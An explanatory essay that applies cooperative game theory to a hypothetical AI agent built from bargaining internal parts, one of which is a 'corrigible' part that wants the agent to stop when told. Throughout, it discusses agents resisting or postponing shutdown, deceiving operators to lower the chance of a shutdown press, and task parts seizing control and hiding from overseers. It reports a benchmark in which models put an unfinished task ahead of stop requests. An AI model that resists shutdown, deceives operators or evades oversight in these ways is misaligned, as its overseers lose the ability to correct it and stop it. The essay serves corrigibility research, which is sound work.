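# Core stability and minimum winning coalitions among an agent's internal parts

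## What is a corrigible part, and how can an agent's parts form coalitions?

An artificial agent is corrigible if it is disposed to accept shutdown or correction by its operators, without trying to prevent or provoke either. Most research treats corrigibility as a property of the whole agent. Another approach models the agent as several parts, each with its own goal, and supposes that only one part has the goal that the agent shuts down when told to. Whether the agent obeys a shutdown command then depends on how much influence that part has relative to the others.

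Cooperative game theory is the natural tool for studying how an agent's parts form coalitions. It describes which groups of players form, what each group can gain by acting together, and how the members share the gains. Nobody appears to have published a theorem or an experiment that applies it directly to a corrigible part, so the examples with parts A, B and C are illustrations based on published definitions.

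### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent acts once more, and some of its possible final actions count as shutting down. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U, a rule that assigns a number to each sequence of action, observation and action. The programmers have two ingredients for U: a function U_N, their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want done, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They need a combination that meets five requirements:

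1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

"Subagents" here are new agents that the system builds, not its internal parts. The list reflects a broader idea of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

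The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. It fails unless the reward for shutting down is set just right. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 10 if the agent keeps running, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive them and cut that probability to 0.1, but doing so lowers the task's value to 9. If shutdown is worth 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and deception 8.1. Deception stops being the better option only when shutdown is worth at least 7.75. But if shutdown is worth more than 10.25, the agent gains by raising the probability to 0.9, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, even if this also lowers the task's value to 9. The less manipulation lowers the task's value, the narrower the safe range around 10. Soares and colleagues proved the general versions of both failures.

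Soares and colleagues then tried a correction term that always makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation. The resulting agent shuts down on command and has no incentive to change the odds of a press. But it also has no incentive to make sure that the machinery it builds can be stopped, and it can gain by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss brings 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 to this agent, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent evaluates its options as if the button will stay unpressed. Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two functions would work.

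The philosopher Elliott Thornley later reduced the requirements to three. As Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

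Current systems mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of software work, gave seven models a tool for checking that a request came from the trusted operator, and ran 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on a benchmark of code repairs, 3.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. The highest rate for one model on one set of tasks was 11.7%. Between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, put the task ahead of the request. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed stopping because its repair was finished but not yet submitted. A second model assigned these reasons from the text of the responses, so they do not establish what drove the behaviour, but they do show how an unfinished task can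 conflict with an instruction to stop.

### Agents made of parts

Each construction in *Corrigibility* ends with a single utility function. One could instead keep the task goal and the shutdown goal separate and study how they interact. Thorstad, writing for a different purpose, gives a reason to take this approach seriously. An agent may have several goals, and what serves one may frustrate another. The standard argument that agents will resist shutdown, which starts from the premise that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, therefore needs further assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much each weighs. A model of bargaining parts is one account of where those weights come from.

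The idea that a mind is made of parts is old in AI. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert developed it at MIT in the early 1970s, after building a robot that copied structures made of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts that no single method had been adequate even for that task. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself", and calls them agents. The section *Conflict* imagines a child's mind with a Builder, which stacks blocks, and a Wrecker, which knocks them down. Wrecker activates Builder to have something to smash, but they conflict once the tower is high enough for Wrecker and Builder is still adding to it. Minsky's simplest answer to when Builder should stop is that Wrecker decides, because it activated Builder, but in a realistic mind the choice would depend on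 many other parts.

According to Minsky's Principle of Non-Compromise, reproduced from the book in Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take control. If something similar is true of artificial agents, parts that cannot agree have a reason to settle quickly, even on poor terms.

Minsky's agents are too simple to do much bargaining, however. Singh warns that they are highly specialised and quite unlike people. A typical one is on the scale of a subroutine, and the most common kind only switches on a particular set of others. Coalition theory needs larger parts with recognisable interests. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, suggests a practical test borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a thing counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps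 to predict what it does. Kulveit imagines an AI in which one part tracks helpfulness to the user and another tracks harmlessness. Saying that such a part "wants" something means that attributing that goal to it helps to predict its behaviour, and doesn't imply that it has an inner life.

Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* (2024) presents the version closest to coalition theory. It starts from a worry that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will collapse into one simple objective that is worthless to humans. Existing goals might resist this collapse, and Ngo makes three assumptions to reason about how.

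One assumption is that goals behave as subagents, each aware of its situation and pursuing its own interests, including survival. Ngo concedes that researchers still dispute whether whole AIs have such awareness, and that attributing it to their parts is even more speculative. It seems plausible to Ngo in high-level parts, such as one corresponding to a broad worldview, but less plausible in lower-level ones.

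Ngo also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the ordinary ones shapes how the ordinary ones develop. The objection is that a neural network does not control its own development, since training adjusts it without its consent. Ngo replies that in the long run an AI might select or generate its own training data, choose how it explores or thinks so as to steer the updates, or persuade people to change the training. This assumption is probably the weakest of the three for any system whose developers tightly control its training.

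The last assumption is that external incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but do affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements. Ngo doubts the word "binding", since nobody outside enforces a bargain between two parts of one mind, but hopes that a habit of keeping commitments to one's past self might replace outside enforcement.

The essay's most interesting suggestion about corrigible parts, made almost in passing, is that a part aligned with humans might gain influence because it could easily warn them about the other parts, even if it never does. The operators' presence would then strengthen that part's position without them intervening.

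In 2025 Ngo argued against the usual way of merging goals, which is to maximise a weighted average of the parts' utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in strict proportion to its amount. Maximising a weighted average gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight, and with equal weights every division scores the same. This result depends heavily on the strict proportion. If each further slice matters less than the last, a weighted average can lead to a sensible division. Ngo would instead have the parts agree on a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly, such as a vote or a division of labour in which each part has sole charge of one type of decision. This proposal does not depend on the cake example.

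### Three parts and their coalitions

An agent might have three parts, A, B and C. A and B are task parts. A's goal is to finish a piece of software, and B's is to collect data for a study. An early shutdown would set back both. C is the corrigible part, whose goal is that the agent shuts down when told to. The condition "when told to" matters because a part whose goal was simply to be shut down would have a reason to provoke the operators into shutting the agent down. In the model of Soares and colleagues, setting the reward for shutdown too high produced this failure.

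An agent with a corrigible part is not necessarily corrigible. If A and B decide what the agent does, the agent may ignore the button even though C is still intact. Ngo's picture of goals that protect their own survival also needs to be qualified for C. C can resist being overruled by A and B, and must do so to have any influence, but it must not resist operators who decide to change C itself.

In game theory, the three parts are players, a coalition is any group of players, and the grand coalition contains all of them. The characteristic function v gives the total value v(S) that each coalition S can secure by itself. Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, also requires that the empty coalition be worth nothing and that extra members never reduce a coalition's value. In Strass's example, three hospitals need x-ray machines. A $5 million machine serves one or two hospitals, and a $9 million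 machine serves all three. The characteristic function gives the amount each coalition saves compared with buying separately: nothing for one hospital, $5 million for two that share a machine, and $6 million for all three.

Suppose the agent's parts A and B can each secure 2 units alone, and C alone can secure 0. A and B together secure 8, because their tasks share tools and intermediate results. Either of them with C secures 4, and all three together secure 12. C does no task work, but in this example the operators grant more access to an agent that reliably stops, so A and B gain by including C.

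To model who is in charge, rather than only what each coalition is worth, game theorists use a simple game, in which every coalition either wins or loses. Winning here means controlling what the agent does. In a simple game, v takes only the values 0 and 1, the grand coalition wins, and a winning coalition still wins when others join it. *Fishburn Numbers Count Homogeneous Games* (2026) sets out a common way to specify such a game, in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. For example, A could have weight 4, B 3 and C 2, with a quota of 5 out of 9.

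| Coalition | Value it can secure | Weight | Control of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | loses |
| B | 2 | 3 | loses |
| C | 0 | 2 | loses |
| A and B | 8 | 7 | wins; minimal |
| A and C | 4 | 6 | wins; minimal |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | wins; minimal and minimum |
| A, B and C | 12 | 9 | wins; not minimal |

A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose if any one member left. All three pairs are minimal. A minimum winning coalition is the smallest winning coalition, which by weight is B with C. So a tendency to form the smallest winning coalition would not necessarily exclude the corrigible part. If the weights were instead 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, the minimum would be A with B, which excludes C.

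"Smallest" can also refer to the number of members, and the two measures can pick out different coalitions. *The topology of simple games* (2025) gives a game of four players in which players 1 and 2 form one minimal winning coalition and players 2, 3 and 4 form another. Only the pair is minimum by number of members. But weights of 2, 3, 1 and 1 with a quota of 5 produce the same game, and both coalitions then weigh exactly 5, so both are minimum by weight. Predictions that "the minimum winning coalition" will form are therefore ambiguous unless we specify how to measure size.

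The coalition of A, B and C is stable if the parts can divide its value so that no smaller group would do better alone. The set of such divisions is called the core. Whether A and B would take control of the agent and leave C out is a separate question. With the values in the table, a split of 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C gives the task parts, A and B, a total of 10. They could secure only 8 without C, so they have no reason to leave. If the prize is instead control itself, a fixed amount that the winners divide among themselves, A and B can win it without C, and anything C receives reduces their share. But under a unanimity rule, A and B could not take control without C, no matter how much they stood to gain.

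### What the parts would be sharing

This arithmetic depends on "value" meaning something inside an agent. It could be compute, for example, because a designer can measure processing time in units and one part can use what another gives up.

Attention is another. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from a research programme in which Ngo was a mentor, describes preferences as competing for a place in the agent's thinking. Most are dormant most of the time. For example, Bob's veganism affects his daily shopping, but his loyalty to his family stays dormant until they cook him chicken for Christmas and the two preferences conflict. A preference that comes up often tends to gain power over the others. On that account, C starts at a disadvantage, because shutdown requests are rare and its goal would lie dormant between them.

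Control of the agent's actions is the most direct candidate and also the hardest to divide. The split of 5, 5 and 2 assumed transferable utility, meaning that members can divide a coalition's value in any proportions. This requires something like a currency that every part values equally. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, describes transferable utility as a special case. In general, a coalition has a set of possible payoff combinations, each with one figure per member, rather than a single total to divide. The general case looks more realistic for A, B and C, because extra compute does not compensate C for an ignored shutdown command unless C can use the compute to make the next command more likely to succeed.

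A result by Lee, Kondor and Ngo supports the same conclusion. They represent agents as probability distributions over outcomes and ask when a merged agent can leave every member strictly better off. This is sometimes possible with three or more outcomes, but never with two. If the parts only had to settle whether the agent stops or continues, no merger in this model would benefit all of them. A bargain that benefits C and all the task parts would therefore have to involve something besides the button.

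The parts could still divide control by chance or by time. For example, the agent might obey seven commands in ten, or obey only after it finishes its current task. Either would be an ordinary compromise between A, B and C, but it would break the first requirement on the 2015 list.

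## When is a coalition of all the parts stable?

A split of 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C was stable because A and B could not do better by themselves. Stability was easy to achieve in that example because the three parts together earned far more than any pair. Suppose instead that a single part earns 0, because no part can run the agent alone, and that larger coalitions earn v(AB) = 80, v(AC) = v(BC) = 50 and v(ABC) = 100, perhaps in hours of compute.

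### The core

Let x_A, x_B and x_C be the three parts' shares. A division belongs to the core if the shares add up to exactly v(ABC) and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). In this game the conditions are:

- x_A + x_B + x_C = 100
- x_A + x_B ≥ 80
- x_A + x_C ≥ 50
- x_B + x_C ≥ 50
- no share is below 0

If the members of a coalition receive less than they could secure together, they can leave and divide the larger amount so that each of them gains. Game theorists say that the coalition blocks the division. A and B would block equal shares of 33⅓, because together they would receive 66⅔ but could earn 80. No coalition would block a division of 45, 45 and 10, and the same is true of many other divisions. The core includes all of them without ranking them, and it is not a standard of fairness. The textbook chapter *The Core* gives an example in which the Shapley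 value, a well-known rule for fair division, lies outside the core.

The idea predates game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) described bargaining in which some parties to a contract may drop it without the others' consent and make a new one, which Edgeworth called recontracting. A "final settlement" is a contract that no recontracting can change. Edgeworth was writing about markets but thought that some of the reasoning also applied to "the political struggle for power". HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* explains that a party can't refuse a deal merely in the hope of a better one, but needs an actual alternative. If Robinson Crusoe proposes a three-way trade that Friday and Quixote each dislike, they can reject it only if they would do better by trading with each other.

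The modern definition of the core came from Princeton in the early 1950s. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits D. B. Gillies with the first explicit definition, although John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already used the idea. Shubik (1992), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that Gillies studied the relevant properties in a 1953 thesis, that Lloyd Shapley probably named the core, and that students discussed its resemblance to Edgeworth's work. Shubik also lists Marvin Minsky, who wrote about the society of mind some twenty years later, among the people at Princeton interested in game theory. Shubik's 1959 paper brought the core into economics, according to Gordon (2000) in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*.

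### How much the grand coalition must be worth

A stable division can exist even if the three parts earn less than 100 together, but they must earn at least 90. Adding the requirements of the three pairs counts each share twice, so twice the total must be at least 80 + 50 + 50 = 180.

When v(ABC) is exactly 90, the only stable division gives 40 to A, 40 to B and 10 to C. A and B together need at least 80, which leaves at most 10 for C. A and C need at least 50, which leaves at most 40 for B, and B and C likewise leave at most 40 for A. These maximums add up to 90, so every part must receive its maximum. If the total is larger, the parts can start from this division and give the surplus to anyone, because a larger share never violates a requirement. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when v(ABC) is at least 90.

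So the coalition of all three parts can be unstable even if C makes the agent more productive. If all three parts earn 85, C adds 5 to what A and B earn alone, but however they divide the 85, some pair could earn more on its own than its combined share. The three hospitals in Strass's example have the same problem. Working together is the cheapest arrangement for the city and saves $6 million, but since any two hospitals can save $5 million, it would be stable only if it saved at least $7.5 million.

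Olga Bondareva, in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently found the test that works for any number of players. Give every coalition smaller than the grand coalition a weight between 0 and 1. The weights are balanced if, for each player, the weights of all the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which assumes transferable utility, states that the core is non-empty if and only if every balanced set of weights satisfies

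Σ w(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where w(S) is the weight of coalition S and N is the grand coalition.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games: Core and Shapley Value*, suggests thinking of the weights as fractions of time. Balanced weights then describe a timetable in which each part divides its whole day among coalitions, and all members of a coalition spend the same fraction of the day in it. A coalition that works for half the day earns half its value. The theorem's condition is that the grand coalition earns at least as much as any timetable of smaller coalitions.

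In the running game, the parts could spend half the day in each of their two pairs and earn 40 + 25 + 25 = 90. If A and B worked together all day while C worked alone, they would earn 80. Pairing C with A or B all day would earn 50, and working separately would earn nothing. Every other timetable is a mixture of these five, so none earns more than 90. Ray points out that in any game, there are infinitely many balanced sets of weights, but only a finite number of basic ones need checking.

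With more parts, the weights can be unequal. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) gives an example with four players. Player 1 spends a third of the day with each of the others, who spend the remaining two-thirds of their day as a group of three. If player 1 is a corrigible part, C, and the others are task parts, then to be stable the grand coalition must be worth at least a third of what C's three pairs earn in total, plus two-thirds of what the task parts earn without C.

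For one half of the proof, we take any division in the core, multiply each coalition's requirement by its weight, and add the results. Each player's weights add up to 1, so each share counts exactly once. The shares add up to v(N), so v(N) is at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' values. The other half can use linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under constraints like those above. One problem is to find the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition. Its dual is to find the timetable that earns the most. A standard theorem guarantees that the two problems have the same answer. In the running game, both answers are 90. The smallest payment gives the players 40, 40 and 10, and the best timetable has each pair work for half a day.

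### The most that C can receive

For a corrigible part, the most important limit comes from the requirement that A and B together receive at least v(AB). C can only have what is left, so its share cannot exceed v(ABC) − v(AB), the amount C adds by joining the other two. In the running game this is 20, even though C could earn 50 with either A or B. The same reasoning limits every player's share to its marginal contribution, the amount the grand coalition would lose without that player.

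C's ability to work with A or B separately does not raise this maximum, but it can guarantee C a minimum share. A and B can each receive at most v(ABC) − 50. If these two amounts add up to less than the total, C must receive at least the difference.

| v(ABC) | C's smallest stable share | C's largest stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | no stable division | no stable division |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 15 |
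| 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 110 | 0 | 30 |

Raising the value of the grand coalition increases the most that C can receive, but it also removes C's guarantee of a share. If the coalition is worth 90, A and B must give C at least 10 to keep it together. If it is worth 100, they can take 50 each and give C nothing. C cannot make A a better offer, because A and C could earn only 50 together and A already has that much. Success could therefore weaken the bargaining position of C, the corrigible part, at least if C's contribution does not grow along with the rest.

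If C adds nothing to what A and B earn, its share must be zero. Strass illustrates this with shoemakers. One hundred have a left shoe each, 101 have a right shoe each, and a pair sells for $10. If any right-shoe maker received something, the other 200 people could leave that person out and still sell 100 pairs. The only division in the core gives $10 to each left-shoe maker and nothing to the right-shoe makers. A corrigible part that adds nothing is like the spare right shoe. It gains nothing by staying, but it has no reason to leave because it earns nothing alone.

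Giving C nothing does not always make the full coalition stable. If v(ABC) were 80 in the running game, A and B would have to take all of it. One of them would then have 40 or less, and could leave to earn 50 with C.

Including C might also lower the total. Suppose the three parts together earn only 75, because answering shutdown commands interrupts the work. A and B would need 80 between them, which would leave C with −5, and C can get 0 alone, so no division is stable. This case violates Strass's rule that extra members never reduce a coalition's value, but it is a natural worry about a corrigible part, whose purpose is sometimes to stop work that the other parts want to continue.

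C's marginal contribution is only an upper limit on its share in a stable division, and C may have to receive less because of what the other parts can earn without it. In another four-player game from Shapley and Shubik, single players earn 0, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, while player 4 earns 0 with any one partner. If player 4 is the corrigible part, it adds 1 to what the other three earn. Yet it can receive at most ½ in a stable division, because each pair of task parts must receive at least the 1 it can earn alone, which requires at least 1½ for the three task parts together.

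In the same game, C, the corrigible part, also helps the task parts reach a stable division. By themselves, the three task parts earn 1 and cannot divide it stably. C adds enough value that they can all receive ½, and no group can do better.

### When oversight supplies C's value

C does no task work, so its contribution has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the operators. Suppose A and B can run the agent without C and earn 100, but the operators catch them with probability q, in which case they lose everything. On average they earn 100(1 − q). If all three parts cooperate, the agent accepts shutdown commands and the parts earn 100 − c, where c is the amount lost to those interruptions. Every other coalition earns 0.

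A and B must together receive at least 100(1 − q). The grand coalition has 100 − c to divide, so it can give them this much only if c is at most 100q. This condition is also sufficient, because the parts can give A and B 100(1 − q), in any proportions, and C the rest, and no other coalition could earn anything by leaving. C's share can be at most 100q − c.

Suppose accepting shutdown reduces the total payoff by 5, so that all three parts together earn 95. If the chance of being caught is 20%, A and B expect 80 without C, so a stable division can give C up to 15. At 5%, A and B expect 95 without C, so any stable division gives C nothing. At 3%, they expect 97, which is more than all three earn together, so no division is stable.

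C's place in the coalition therefore depends on how likely A and B think the operators are to catch them, rather than on anything C produces, since A and B have to choose before they know whether they will be caught. If A and B became better at hiding, or overestimated how well they could hide, the coalition could become unstable even if the operators changed nothing. The size of the penalty also matters. If A and B lost only half of their earnings when caught, the condition would be that c is at most 50q. At a 20% chance of detection, the highest cost of shutdown at which the coalition is stable would fall from 20 to 10.

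Ngo suggests that an aligned part might gain influence from its ability to warn humans. This fits the game well, because q is larger when C can give such a warning. Serrano notes that a characteristic function assumes outsiders cannot stop a coalition from earning its value, so the game has no separate step in which an excluded C responds. The value of q must therefore already include any warning.

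The cost c may also change while the agent works, as the unsubmitted repair in the tests by Biyani and colleagues suggests. If an agent had bargaining parts that could renegotiate at any time, an average cost of 5 would not show that the coalition was stable. With a 20% chance of detection, A and B would have a reason to break away at any moment when stopping costs 30.

### Dividing a fixed prize by majority

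Oversight can hold the coalition together because leaving C out lowers what A and B can expect to get. But if the parts are only dividing a fixed prize, such as control of what the agent does next, A and B lose nothing by leaving C out. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and any two parts can take it, as in the earlier example with voting weights of 4, 3 and 2.

The parts might begin with an equal division and then make each other better offers:

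| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share equally | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| A offers B an even split | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C offers B more than A did | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A offers C more than it has | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B offers A more than it has | 55 | 45 | 0 |

At every step, both members of the new pair gain, and the part they leave out can make the next offer. The last row leaves C with nothing, so C could offer B 50 and keep 50. No division ends the sequence, because at least one part always has a positive share. The other two then have less than 100 between them and could take the whole prize by forming a coalition.

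Adding up the requirements confirms this. Each of the three pairs must receive at least 100, and each part belongs to two pairs, so the total must be at least 150, but the prize is only 100. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyzes the same game and concludes that, when separate owners control the agents, a designer should expect that any division could be renegotiated. Ray shows that the core is also empty for majority voting among any larger odd number of players, so adding more task parts would not necessarily help.

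C's position here is no worse than A's or B's. The others leave it out in the second row, but it is back in a winning pair in the third. The majority rule causes the instability, and a rule that gave some part a veto would remove it.

### What an empty core predicts

If the core is empty, then whatever division the parts agree on, some group has both the power and a reason to overturn it. Serrano calls this strong instability. This is a prediction about incentives, and it leaves many questions about a real agent unanswered.

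An empty core doesn't imply that the parts will keep making counter-offers forever. Shubik quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's warning that their theory is "thoroughly static", and the core has the same limitation. It doesn't describe who makes the first offer, how quickly the others respond, or when they stop. Training might fix an arrangement between the parts before they can renegotiate it. Leaving might also carry a penalty. If the three parts together earned 85 in the running game, a penalty of 3⅓ on any group that left would be enough to make some division stable.

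An empty core also does not imply that C will be left out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, the stable set, suggests which outcomes are possible. As Ray defines it, no division in the set blocks another in the set, and every division outside the set is blocked by one inside it. In the majority game, the three even splits between two parts form such a set: 50, 50 and 0; 50, 0 and 50; and 0, 50 and 50. Moving from one of these to another never benefits two parts at once. In any other division, at least two parts have less than 50, and both would gain from an even split between them. On this account, two parts share control and the third gets nothing, but the theory does not determine which part that is.

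The core also ignores foresight. In the table of offers, B gains by accepting A's even split and gains again by accepting C's offer, but is left with nothing at the next step. A part that foresaw this might prefer to keep its original 33⅓. Foresight could also lead a group to leave for a poor deal if it expected later moves to bring a better one. Ray treats this as a serious difficulty, because it is unclear which of the many possible chains of moves players should consider when they look ahead.

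The core also leaves out revenge. Shubik, Shapley, John Nash, John McCarthy and Mel Hausner invented a game called "so long, sucker", in which players can win only by forming coalitions and, at some point, double-crossing a partner. When Nash double-crossed McCarthy, McCarthy used his few remaining moves to punish him. Nash protested that McCarthy could have predicted the betrayal with a little calculation. If players expect retaliation, a coalition might hold together even though its members would gain by leaving if no one retaliated.

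## How much influence does the corrigible part have?

In the running game, the stable divisions that make up the core can give C anything from 0 to 20. The Shapley value, which game theorists often treat as a standard of fair division, specifies a single division in which each part gets its average contribution.

### The Shapley value

Imagine that the parts join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever it adds to the parts already there. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the expected amount it adds when all orders are equally likely. In the running game, a single part earns 0, A and B earn 80, either of them with C earns 50, and all three earn 100. Three parts can join in six orders:

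| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 230 | 230 | 140 |
| Average | 38.3 | 38.3 | 23.3 |

With more players, it is quicker to group the orders by who has already arrived. The general formula, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, is

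φ_i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that contains player i, s is the number of members of S, and n is the number of players. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which i arrives to complete exactly S. C arrives last in a third of the orders and adds 20. It arrives second, after A alone or B alone, in another third and adds 50. When it arrives first it adds nothing, so its value is 20/3 + 50/3 = 23.3.

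The rule also follows from four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

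The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Additivity is the hardest to defend, because it makes a fair division in one agent depend on how the rule treats other games, which the agent's parts may never play. Neyman's result weakens this objection by showing that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting versions of the original game restricted to some of its players.

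The null player axiom covers only parts that add nothing to any coalition. A part that adds nothing to the grand coalition can still receive a share if it adds something to a smaller one. In Shapley's example, one person owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and a pair sells for $1. The core gives the whole dollar to the left-glove owner, as it did with the shoemakers. The Shapley value gives that owner two-thirds and each of the others a sixth. Shapley interprets the two smaller shares as credit for the bargaining power of the side in oversupply. A corrigible part that A and B could do without would likewise have a positive Shapley value if either of them could use it when working without the other.

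Shapley limits the method to games where utility is transferable and where players can carry out their worst threats against a coalition with very little harm to themselves. If the threats would do them more harm, the characteristic function understates the coalition's strength. C may meet the second condition better than the task parts do. If A and B took over the agent, C could report this to the operators with little harm to its own goal, even if the operators then shut the agent down. A could threaten to ruin the shared work, but A would lose by doing so. John Harsanyi devised a modified characteristic function for cases like A's, where carrying out a threat harms the player who makes it.

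### When the fair division is stable

The Shapley value gives A and B a combined 76.7, but they could earn 80 without C, so they would block that division. C's fair share under the Shapley value is 23.3, but it can receive at most 20 in any stable division.

*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives an exact test of whether the Shapley value is stable in three-player games where two separate groups never lose by merging. Each player gets a score, which is the mean of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds, on average, when it joins second. The Shapley value is stable if and only if no player's score exceeds what that player adds when it joins last. C adds 0 when it joins first and 50 when it joins second, so its score is 25. It adds only 20 when it joins last, so the Shapley value is not stable.

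This problem cannot arise in a convex game, where a player's contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) shows that the core of such a game is large and always contains the Shapley value, which is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points, or corners. Shapley had reported the result in a 1965 memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII*. If the players join in any one order and each is paid what it adds, the division is stable. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and an average of stable divisions is also stable. The running game is not convex, since C adds 50 to A alone but only 20 to A and B together, so some orders give unstable divisions. For example, if the parts join in the order A, C, B, then A and B receive only 50 between them.

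Raising the value of the grand coalition, while the pairs still earn 80, 50 and 50, eventually removes the conflict:

| v(ABC) | C's Shapley value | C's largest stable share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 10 | a stable division exists, but it is not the Shapley value |
| 100 | 23.3 | 20 | the Shapley value is still unstable |
| 105 | 25 | 25 | the Shapley value is just stable |
| 130 | 33.3 | 50 | the game is just convex |

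Dehez and Pacini also calculate that, among three-player games of this kind that have a stable division, 64% have a stable Shapley value and 30% are convex. They assume that all possible values of the pairs are equally likely, but there is no particular reason to expect this of an agent's parts.

C's influence depends on whether it is more useful to the whole agent or to one task part at a time. In the first section's example, C added 2 to what either task part earned alone and 4 to what they earned together. That game is convex, and its Shapley value is the stable split of 5, 5 and 2. The game with oversight is also convex, because C adds nothing until both task parts are present. With a 20% chance of detection and a shutdown cost of 5, C adds 15 to the grand coalition. It arrives last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 5, and A and B have 45 each. In the running game, by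 contrast, C is mainly useful as a substitute partner, so it adds much less for A once A has B.

A designer who wants a single division that is also stable could use the nucleolus, which *The Core* defines as the division that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next most dissatisfied, and so on. In the running game it gives 43.3 each to A and B and 13.3 to C. Every pair then receives 6.7 more than it could earn on its own, but C receives 10 less than its Shapley value.

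### Voting power

If the parts vote on what the agent does, each coalition either wins or loses, and a part's influence depends on how often its vote decides the outcome. Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied the Shapley value to voting in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. If the parts join a coalition one at a time, the part that turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. A part's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

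Suppose A and B have weights of 49 each, C has 2, and a coalition needs 51 to win. Any two parts can win together, so whichever part joins second is pivotal. C joins second in a third of the possible orders, so it has a third of the power with 2% of the weight.

Now suppose there are three task parts with weights of 26 each, and C has 22. Any two task parts have 52 together and win without C. One task part and C have only 48 together and lose. Adding C never changes the result, so C has no power despite having 22% of the weight.

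The relation between weight and power can also be abrupt. In the table, the quota is always 51 out of 100:

| Weights of the task parts | C's weight | C's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 26, 26, 26 | 22 | 0 |
| 25⅔, 25⅔, 25⅔ | 23 | 0 |
| 25⅓, 25⅓, 25⅓ | 24 | 1/4 |

C's weight rises by only one percentage point between the last two rows, but two task parts can no longer reach 51 by themselves. Any three parts can now win and no two can, so all four have equal power.

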